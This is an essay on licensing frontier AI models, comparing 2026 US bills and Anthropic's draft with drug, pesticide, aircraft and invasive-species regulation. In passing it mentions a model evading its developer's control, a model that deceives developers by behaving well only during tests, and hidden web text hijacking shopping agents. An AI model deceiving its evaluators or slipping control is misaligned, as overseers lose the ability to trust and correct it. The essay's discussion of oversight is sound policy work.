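In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in its officials' words and actions after the announcement. By September, senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The plan would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would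 let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### The proposals in December 2026

On 4 December, the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared three federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also covers a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, and what the Trump administration does now.

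| | Must the developer wait? | Who examines the model | When the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes, for approval before release | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, for tests before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the company | If it seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No general approval | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous |
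| Anthropic's draft | No | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | If it poses an imminent risk of a listed kind |
| Current practice | In effect, yes | Federal reviewers, with outside auditors to follow | No licensing statute sets the test |

Only MONITOR creates a licence in the full sense, because a developer that gets no reply must keep waiting to release its model. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that one of the most promising ideas was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and that only a law could make every company accept them. His bill has outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, check developers' work. The bill requires approval before release, so a model that a laboratory uses only internally might never need it.

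The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, covers that gap. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, although only MONITOR includes a licence.

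The sponsors describe SAFE more modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs speaks of civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers could release models without the new tests until September 2028.

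The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The July version would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, register with an under secretary and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power attached. The auditor would mainly check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

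Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself and made the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, but the draft that preceded FRONTIER would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

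Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The Next Web reported in October that the government would also have to prove its case in court.

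The July text of FRONTIER uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, to define a catastrophic risk, but *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". That definition governs what developers must assess, whereas Anthropic's test governs when a model can be blocked, but the choice of adjective still matters. If an examiner found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen in six months, the risk would certainly be material, but a company's lawyers could argue that it wasn't imminent because nobody had started. By the time somebody had, the model would have been on sale for months.

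Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill would make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic told Politico that the draft represents proposals it has advocated since June, and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on.

The comparison with current practice is awkward because much of that practice is informal. An executive order of June 2026 provided for voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's approach. The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire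 external safety auditors.

So American developers already face something close to a licence, but no licensing law sets the standard or the deadline, or provides for an appeal. A statute could do all three, and it would stay in force even if an administration lost interest. But the other bills, like Warner's, will almost certainly lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

### The case for approval

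The strongest reason to check a model before release is that some harm can't be undone. If a model helps someone release a contagious virus, withdrawing the model will not end the epidemic. Anderljung and co-authors add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, and that models spread quickly once people copy or steal them.

The laboratory also holds most of the evidence about whether its model is safe. It has used the model for months and knows which tests it skipped. If officials have only a power to block releases, they need that evidence to show that the model is dangerous. A licence requires the laboratory to show that the model is safe enough, and a laboratory that can't explain what its model does won't get one. This shift in the burden of proof probably matters more than the choice of tests. Anthropic's draft would leave the burden with the government.

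The threat of lawsuits gives developers some reason to be careful, but a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. It is also hard for a careful company to delay a release on its own. If it spends three months on extra tests and its rivals don't, it loses three months of sales. A licence requirement would delay its rivals too.

These arguments support requiring approval only for models that could cause a few kinds of harm. They don't justify a licence for a model whose worst likely fault is bad legal advice, since its users can complain, sue or switch to another product. The case for licensing frontier models in general would have to rest on the chance that any of them could contribute to a catastrophe.

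### No agreed standard

Licensing works badly if nobody knows what makes an applicant safe, which is partly why McKernon and colleagues preferred a register. Even basic terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

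Supporters of licensing can reply that the first standard doesn't have to be complete. It could cover two or three abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and set a test score above which an applicant must show that its safeguards hold. Examiners would improve the tests by using them, and developers would have a reason to help, because they couldn't sell these models until the tests worked. Drug regulators also developed many of their methods after they began approving drugs.

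That reply is reasonable for dangers that people can measure now, but much weaker for the danger that a model will deceive its developers, because such a model might also behave well during the test. An examiner with no reliable test must rely on judgement, and officials usually suffer more for approving something that kills people than for delaying something useful. They may therefore reject many harmless models, and how much is lost as a result depends heavily on how rare the harmful ones are.

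### Incumbents and capture

In a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution, *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, was concerned that licences could protect the leading companies from competition. He also doubted that regulators built for the industrial era could keep up with AI, and preferred an agency that supervised changing standards over one that issued detailed rules.

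The cost of applying for a licence weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If an application costs $20 million, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one. Delay also hurts a smaller company more, since it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

A high threshold partly answers this concern. Rep. Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act by saying that it covers only developers that spend very large amounts on AI, so start-ups can go on building products. But the company most likely to challenge the leaders is the one about to cross the threshold, and a licence would burden it just as it became a serious competitor. A government could reduce that burden by paying for the examination and guaranteeing every applicant a decision date.

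Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Many grew suspicious when Altman called for licensing in 2023. But he later opposed it, and Anthropic's draft avoids licensing altogether. Neither fits the simplest version of the theory, in which the leading companies want licences to keep rivals out. These companies may prefer weak rules to a strict licence, and would still benefit if the licensing agency gradually became lenient.

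Each bill risks regulatory capture in a different way. Government evaluators who sit beside a company's engineers all year, as SAFE proposes, will learn much more than visitors would, but they may come to see problems as the engineers do, and may hope to work for the company. Private examiners under MONITOR and FRONTIER would be further from politics but more dependent on their clients for income.

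Politicians could also misuse licensing. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, could block a release. An administration that disliked how a model answered political questions might use safety as a pretext to delay it. Goodman's concern about letting the FTC deregister agent providers applies more strongly here, because a delay of a few months can ruin a frontier model's commercial value. The law could require officials to publish their reasons and let judges review them quickly. A narrow list of grounds for refusal would help most, and Anthropic's draft is useful on this point.

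### Open weights and falling costs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. A licence can keep dangerous abilities scarce only while few people can afford to build models that have them. If the cost of reaching a given ability halves each year, a model that costs $500 million to build today will cost about $16 million in five years. By then a government would have to police thousands of possible developers, some of them abroad. It couldn't stop a foreign laboratory from publishing weights that the government's own citizens could download.

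They also thought that licensing could make society more fragile by leaving fewer developers. More products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws. If hidden text on a web page could hijack one shopping agent, it might hijack every agent built on the same model. They wanted more effort to go into defences that work regardless of who built the model, such as fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

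Supporters of a licence can accept the point about cost, because a five-year delay before an ability becomes cheap would still give hospitals time to prepare and software companies time to repair their products. The delay is worth much less if an unlicensed foreign model reaches the same level in six months. A licence would therefore give people time to build the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

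Some developers of open models say that a licence would end open release, because no applicant can guarantee how strangers will use its weights. For most models that would be a serious loss, since researchers and small companies rely on open weights. But for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, requiring approval is easiest to justify for open release, because the authority cannot undo it. A developer can release a closed model to a few customers first, watch how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A law could reasonably require approval for open release of a frontier model while giving officials only the power to block a closed one. None of the bills appears to make this distinction.

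### Tools that miss their aim

Guha and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A proposal may not suit the harm it is meant to prevent, which they call vertical misalignment, or it may set one public value against another, which they call horizontal misalignment. They argue that a single scheme can't make AI safe, fair, accurate and private at once, because measures that serve one aim can damage another.

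Licensing models is a poor way to prevent some harms. If an employer uses software to reject older applicants, the fault may lie in how the employer set it up, and an examiner who tested the underlying model a year earlier would not have seen it. Existing employment discrimination law would probably do more. Guha and colleagues point out that problems that seem to require AI regulation sometimes require reform of another law. For example, a government could make pathogens harder to produce by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, whichever model the buyer had consulted.

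Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) makes a related argument. A marketing manager and a fraudster could ask a model for the same polite email to a company's customers, and neither the model nor an examiner can distinguish them by the email. The difference lies in who sends it and what it links to, which perhaps only the email provider or the recipient can see.

The argument is persuasive for fraud, where nearly everything the criminal needs is also useful to honest people. It is less persuasive for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, which few people have a legitimate reason to want. Examiners can check whether a model gives such help, and developers can reserve it for verified scientists. The 2026 bills concentrate on dangers of this sort, so they suit their aim better than the 2023 framework, whose licensing proposal also covered uses such as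 facial recognition.

Conflicts between values remain even in a narrow licensing scheme. Examiners need deep access to a model to test it well, but each person with that access could steal or leak it. Limiting open release for safety also reduces the number of outsiders who can find faults.

### Licensing the examiners instead

In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensing private regulators instead. In their "regulatory market", the government would decide what results it wanted these regulators to achieve, and each AI developer would have to hire one and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to achieve those results, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed.

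Suppose the government decides that no model may give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might test each version of an AI laboratory's model before release. Another might test less often but monitor the laboratory's customers continuously. The laboratory would choose between the two regulators. Officials wouldn't need to design either method, which would help an agency that can't match the industry's salaries or speed.

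The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies, paid by bond issuers, gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences.

It is difficult to judge a regulator by its results when the result is the absence of a rare disaster. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has a 90 per cent chance. The government could learn very little by comparing their records. It would have to measure something more frequent, perhaps by secretly giving regulators models with planted faults and counting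 how many of the faults they found.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. In 2023, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this using evolutionary game theory, with a model in which companies and regulators gradually copy more successful strategies. Rewarding regulators only when they caught unsafe conduct worked badly, because companies adjusted their behaviour to the level of scrutiny and regulators then gained little from inventing better methods. It worked better to reward every regulator by default and withhold the reward from any that missed something it should have caught. This result comes from a simplified model, not from observed regulators, and a government could apply it only if it could find out what regulators had missed.

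Several current proposals use parts of this design. New York's October bill would have the state license independent examiners, and MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. Under Anthropic's draft, private evaluators would compete for work but would only have to register. A laboratory's payment could not depend on the evaluation's result, so it could not pay extra for a favourable one. But the laboratory could still switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year, and the government could not punish that evaluator for excessive leniency by revoking its licence, because it would not need one.

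## What does the licensing of drugs, pesticides and aircraft show?

Supporters of an AI licence often point to medicines and aircraft, which American companies can't sell until a government agency approves them. Pesticides need the same kind of approval. All three systems are old enough to provide evidence of how approval goes wrong and the consequences of those mistakes.

### How a drug reaches the market

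In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that the next year Congress made companies give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials showing that a drug works.

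A company now begins with laboratory and animal studies. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to review it. FDA's *Step 3* describes the trials that follow:

- Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people. Researchers find out what dose the body can tolerate.
- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and can last two years. It provides more data on safety and helps researchers design the next phase.
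- Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. Researchers test whether the drug helps, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

About 70 per cent of drugs that enter trials pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass the third. So only six or seven of every 100 get through all three, and many of the failures happen while few people are taking the drug.

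Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that a trial in which 3,000 people take it will include no cases. Once 5 million people have taken the drug, about 500 will have had liver failure. The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after approval. Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the agency can order more studies, require stronger warnings or withdraw its approval.

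### Harm that approval misses, and harm from delay

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, significant safety problems had emerged in 32 per cent of them (Brennan, 2017). The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval (Medical Xpress, 2017). Most of these problems led to a new warning, though the drug may still be worth taking. Companies withdrew only three of the 222 drugs. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons.

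Downing's team found more problems among drugs that the FDA had approved through a faster route or close to a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) looked at 52 cancer drugs approved through the faster route, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of longer survival. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. The study didn't compare them with cancer drugs approved the ordinary way, so it can't show that faster approval caused the safety problems.

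Another of their results may matter more for AI. The FDA had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses for 13 of the drugs, and it later took action on 12 of those, compared with 24 of the other 39. It probably found some problems because it had required the analyses, though it may also have asked for them where it already suspected trouble.

The number of drugs is a poor measure of harm, because one widely used drug can do more damage than dozens of others. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when the company withdrew it because it caused heart attacks. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of these cases were fatal, as the estimate implies, the drug killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. Another FDA official dismissed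 the estimated deaths as the product of a mathematical model full of assumptions.

Deaths from delay are harder to count, since nobody can name the patients whom a missing drug would have saved. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion essay, gives the example of beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure. The first one reached Americans three years after Europeans, and the FDA then took most of a decade to approve it for blood pressure. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays. However, the FDA never approved practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors prescribed in the early 1970s. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens before its maker withdrew it.

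Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both errors. They studied a series of laws, beginning in 1992, under which companies pay the FDA fees and the agency aims to review applications by set deadlines. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000.

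That second figure is probably much too low. Philipson and colleagues estimated the harm from voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Using their figure of 16 years lost per death, 39,000 deaths from Vioxx would amount to more than 600,000 lost years of life, about twice their highest estimate of the benefit. This reverses their conclusion only if the deadlines caused the FDA to approve Vioxx, and a slower review might have missed the danger too. Still, an agency's record can depend on one or two large mistakes, and this would probably be even more true for frontier AI.

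An agency can also be too strict about one product and too lax about another. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones, for each of 25 deadly diseases. It was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a doubtful drug, but 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. The figures depend on how one values each harm. Licensing a general-purpose AI model makes the problem worse, since one approval would cover both trivial and dangerous uses.

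The FDA is still changing its standard of evidence for drugs. For decades it normally asked for two successful large trials. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 two senior officials announced that one good trial with supporting evidence would now be the default (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). They argued that a second trial doesn't make up for a badly designed first one, and that each trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, said that more than half of approvals already relied on a single trial with other evidence. Peter Pitts, another former official, objected that the agency hadn't disclosed the data behind the decision or whom it had consulted.

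### Why approval suits drugs better than models

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether this system could work for frontier models. Under what they call "approval regulation", a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its decision at least partly on the results. For this to work, the regulator needs a defined product, a measurable outcome and experiments it can trust.

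Drug trials can usually test a stable product, measure a clear outcome and show whether the drug caused it. A tablet with 20 milligrams of a known chemical is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. Researchers can count outcomes such as heart attacks. If they assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, they can attribute a large difference between the groups to the drug.

An AI model is harder to define than a drug, because firms keep adding tools to it and no single applicant controls the finished product. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier model could cause harm, let alone estimate how likely each one is. A model's worst harms could also fall on people who don't use it, whereas a bad drug mostly injures those who take it.

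Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which could make approval more practical later. Experts convened by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, also thought the FDA's approach best suited finished applications. In the institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, they add that a regulator has to weigh a product's benefits as well as its harms, and that good evidence on the benefits of AI is scarce.

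An examiner can test whether a shopping agent finds the right chairs and stays within its budget. But the benefits and harms of the general-purpose model behind the agent depend on thousands of products that other firms haven't built yet.

### Pesticides and the meaning of a label

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must weigh a pesticide's harm against its benefits and refuse to register it if the harm would be unreasonable. Selling an unregistered pesticide is generally illegal, so registration is in effect a licence.

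The licence also covers only particular uses. The label states which crops a farmer may spray, how much to apply and what precautions to take. Spraying a crop that isn't on the label breaks federal law. Drug approval restricts use less, because American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose.

A label would suit the café owner's shopping agent. The label might allow purchases of up to $1,000 but not loans or bank transfers, and the firm would have to submit more evidence before adding those. The café owner would also break the rules if she used the agent to apply for a loan. For a general chatbot, officials would have to list thousands of uses on the label, or write one that allowed "any lawful purpose" and restricted almost nothing.

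The EPA examines a pesticide's active ingredient as well as the finished product. A firm that buys a registered ingredient usually doesn't have to repeat the supplier's safety studies. An AI law could similarly let a small firm that builds on a laboratory's model rely on the laboratory's tests and test only what the firm had added. But the laboratory can replace the model behind an online service overnight, which a pesticide supplier can't do with an ingredient it has already delivered. The firm would therefore need advance notice of changes and time to repeat its tests.

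Since 1978 the EPA has also been able to grant conditional registration, which lets a company start selling a pesticide before it has finished every study. In 2003 the agency conditionally registered clothianidin, an insecticide, and asked for a field study of its long-term effects on honeybees. EPA scientists initially accepted the study, which arrived in 2007. In 2010, after farmers had been using the insecticide for seven years, they found that the study had serious flaws.

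The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that it couldn't establish how many pesticides had conditional registrations. EPA staff couldn't change a product's status in the agency's database after the missing studies arrived, and they had labeled some registrations "conditional" that didn't legally qualify. The EPA also had no reliable way to track whether companies had met their deadlines for submitting studies.

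A firmer condition worked better for flubendiamide, another insecticide, which the EPA registered in 2008. The makers agreed to give up the registration if the agency found that the product caused unreasonable harm. In 2016 the EPA decided that flubendiamide endangered small freshwater animals. Bayer refused to give up the registration, but the agency cancelled it and won the appeal that July. A provisional licence for an AI model should probably go further and expire automatically unless the developer submits the missing test results. The developer would then have a strong reason to finish the tests, even if the agency wasn't keeping track.

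### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and individual aircraft separately. A manufacturer first agrees with the agency on tests to show that the design is safe, then runs them on the ground and in the air. If the design passes, it gets a type certificate. A production certificate allows the company to make copies, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, because a factory can make mistakes when building a safe design.

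*Certified Safe* would adapt the first of these steps to AI. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and the experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions of its use. The proposal cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010, with over 10 million flights a year.

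That record needs qualifying. In January 2025, after the proposal came out, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people, though neither aircraft's design was the main cause. Much of the safety of flying also comes from pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation. And an American count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

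The FAA delegates much of its certification work to approved employees of the manufacturer, since the company knows the design best and the agency has too few engineers. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing made the system about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Pilots' manuals didn't mention the system. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

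The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was in October 2018. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and several other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Many safe aircraft have gone through the same delegated process. It failed here because Boeing controlled both the testing and what the FAA knew about design changes. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for the agency. AI regulators are short of specialists and will face similar pressure to delegate. If they do, the people who run the tests need to be able to contact the regulator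 directly, and developers should have to report any change that could make an earlier test result out of date.

A regulator can still miss defects after taking certification work back from the company. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers in Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. By then the FAA itself was issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, but its inspectors would have had to look behind a cabin wall to see that the bolts were missing.

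Copies of a model are identical, so inspecting each one would reveal little about the model itself. But a copy can have a wrong setting, much as a single aircraft can have a missing bolt. A shopping agent, for example, might start work without its spending limit. Software could check the settings whenever a copy starts.

### When the product keeps changing

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the original 737 of 1967, so Boeing could rely partly on earlier approvals and focus on what was new. Relying on earlier approvals is reasonable when engineers can work out what a change affects.

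Examiners often can't tell which of an AI model's behaviors a change will affect. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model wrote insecure code and also advised users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. An examiner who retested only the model's coding would have missed this.

The FDA already faces the problem with medical devices that use AI, and has authorised more than 1,250 of them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), most use fixed algorithms that reviewers can examine, and it is an open question whether the same approach will work for devices that adapt or generate open-ended answers. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as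 long as it follows the plan.

The firm behind the shopping agent could require every new version to complete 30,000 simulated orders without once exceeding its spending limit. If a version passed, the firm could be 95 per cent confident that it would overspend on fewer than one in 10,000 similar orders. No drug company could afford a trial of that size for each small change, but a software firm might run one overnight. However, the result would be weak evidence about orders unlike those in the test, which fraudsters would look for.

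| Feature | A shopping agent | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in stages | Works well, with low spending limits at first | Works for common faults, but one early user could cause a catastrophe |
| Approval for listed uses | Works if the list is short | Works only for a few banned or restricted uses |
| Advance approval of updates | Works for faults that a fixed test can catch | Weak, because retraining can change unrelated behaviour |
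| Monitoring after approval | Works well if the firm keeps logs | Works for closed models, but not once others have downloaded the weights |

Staged trials would be useful mainly if the developer and the regulator agreed beforehand on what would stop the trials. A laboratory that has already promised its customers a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Researchers running Phase 3 drug trials have to state in advance what they will measure, which makes it harder for a company to pick whichever result looks best.

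Monitoring could work better for AI than for drugs. The FDA often learns of a side effect only if a doctor suspects the drug and files a report, while an AI firm can search its logs for every order above the limit. The search would still miss some harm, such as a dealer's loss on chairs that the café owner sent back. A law would therefore need to require the firm to look for problems and to accept complaints from people who aren't its customers.

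Outsiders also need to see the evidence the regulator has seen. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared 519 public summaries of FDA-cleared AI devices with a set of guidelines for trustworthy medical AI, and found large gaps in every area and little improvement over time. The summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA received, so the gaps don't prove that the devices are unsafe. But hospitals often can't find out whether a cleared device was tested on patients like their own.

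## Does the control of new plants and animals offer a model for AI?

Governments have spent more than a century deciding which foreign plants and animals to let in. Unlike a licensed drug, a plant or animal can multiply and spread far beyond the place where it was introduced. Most introduced species turn out to be harmless, but a few do enormous damage, and officials have to decide before they know which is which. A regulator who had to approve AI agents would be in much the same position.

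### Prohibited and permitted lists

With a prohibited list, people may import any species that isn't on the list, while with a permitted list they may import only the species on it. The choice matters most for a species that nobody has studied, because only a prohibited list would let it in.

The United States mainly uses a prohibited list for animals. Under the Lacey Act of 1900, people may import any foreign animal that the Interior Department has not designated as "injurious". Sagoff (2009), in *Who Is the Invader?*, explains that the burden of proof falls on those who think a species is dangerous. The list then contained only several dozen animals. Many ecologists would reverse the burden and treat every proposed species as a potential problem until research suggests otherwise. The Environmental Law Institute wrote a model state law on this principle, but by 2007 no state had fully adopted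 it.

Sagoff opposes the stricter approach. He accepts that the state may act against species that threaten health or farming, but thinks "harm to the natural environment" is too vague to enforce. His example is purple loosestrife, a flowering plant that several states order landowners to remove, although some reviews found little evidence that it does damage. Some ecologists still consider it harmful. This disagreement partly supports Sagoff, since an examiner can't apply a test for harm until someone has defined harm.

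A government can also combine lists with permits. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2026) describes how Florida does this. Nobody there may keep a tiger or a chimpanzee as a pet. Keeping a wolf or an alligator requires a permit that costs $140 a year, while permits for many less dangerous animals are free.

Among the American AI bills, the MONITOR Act would work like a permitted list for frontier models, and Anthropic's draft like a prohibited list.

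### Australia's weed test

Australia went further than most countries towards a permitted list for plants. When someone asks to import a plant, officials identify it and check whether it is already on the permitted or the prohibited list. If it is on neither, they put it through the Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire adopted in the 1990s. They normally then add the species to one of the two lists, based on the result.

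The questionnaire has 49 questions about where a species grows, its history in other countries, its undesirable traits and its biology. Officials must answer at least ten, including two on history and geography and two on undesirable traits. Each answer earns between −3 and 5 points, according to *Relationship of alien species continues in a foreign land*, which applied the questionnaire to banksia shrubs in South Africa. Officials accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and need more information about one that scores from 1 to 6.

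Suppose a nursery wants to import a flowering shrub into Australia. The shrub gets up to 4 points if the climate suits it, 1 because gardeners will plant it, and 1 because it produces seeds that can grow. If it gets the full 4 points for climate, it has 6 in total, and thorns would add a seventh and lead to rejection. To get the shrub accepted, the nursery would need answers that take off at least 6 points. For example, the nursery might show that people have thoroughly domesticated the shrub (−3), that its seeds don't travel on the wind (−1) or float (−1), and that it doesn't regrow from broken pieces (−1).

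If nobody knows whether the climate suits a plant, the plant still gets the full risk points for climate, so a lack of evidence counts against it. By contrast, a developer that had run no safety tests could presumably still register under the 2023 proposal for a register of frontier models.

Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, examined how well the test performed on 370 species that already grew in Australia. The test rejected 70 to 75 per cent of the weeds outright and accepted 40 to 54 per cent of the harmless plants, depending on whose definition of a weed Smith used. Published lists treated 134 of the plants as harmless, but a panel of weed managers considered half of those to be weeds.

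If a weed that officials held for more study counts as caught, the test's overall accuracy was 76 or 85 per cent, depending on the definition of a weed. Even these figures overstate how well the test would work in practice, because 77 per cent of the sample were weeds by the panel's definition, while most of the plants people want to import are harmless. A test that catches most weeds will look accurate on such a sample even if it is poor at recognising harmless plants.

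Smith also found that many of the questions added little. When she treated each species as a separate case, the answers to 18 questions differed significantly between weeds and harmless plants. But related plants share traits, so 20 thorny weeds from one family are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Once she allowed for family relationships, only two questions distinguished weeds from harmless plants in all three of the large plant groups she examined. Both were about how seeds spread, one by water and the other by people accidentally carrying them. An AI regulator could also mistake related cases for independent evidence. If 50 shopping agents use the same underlying model, a test that sorts them correctly may work only for agents that use that model.

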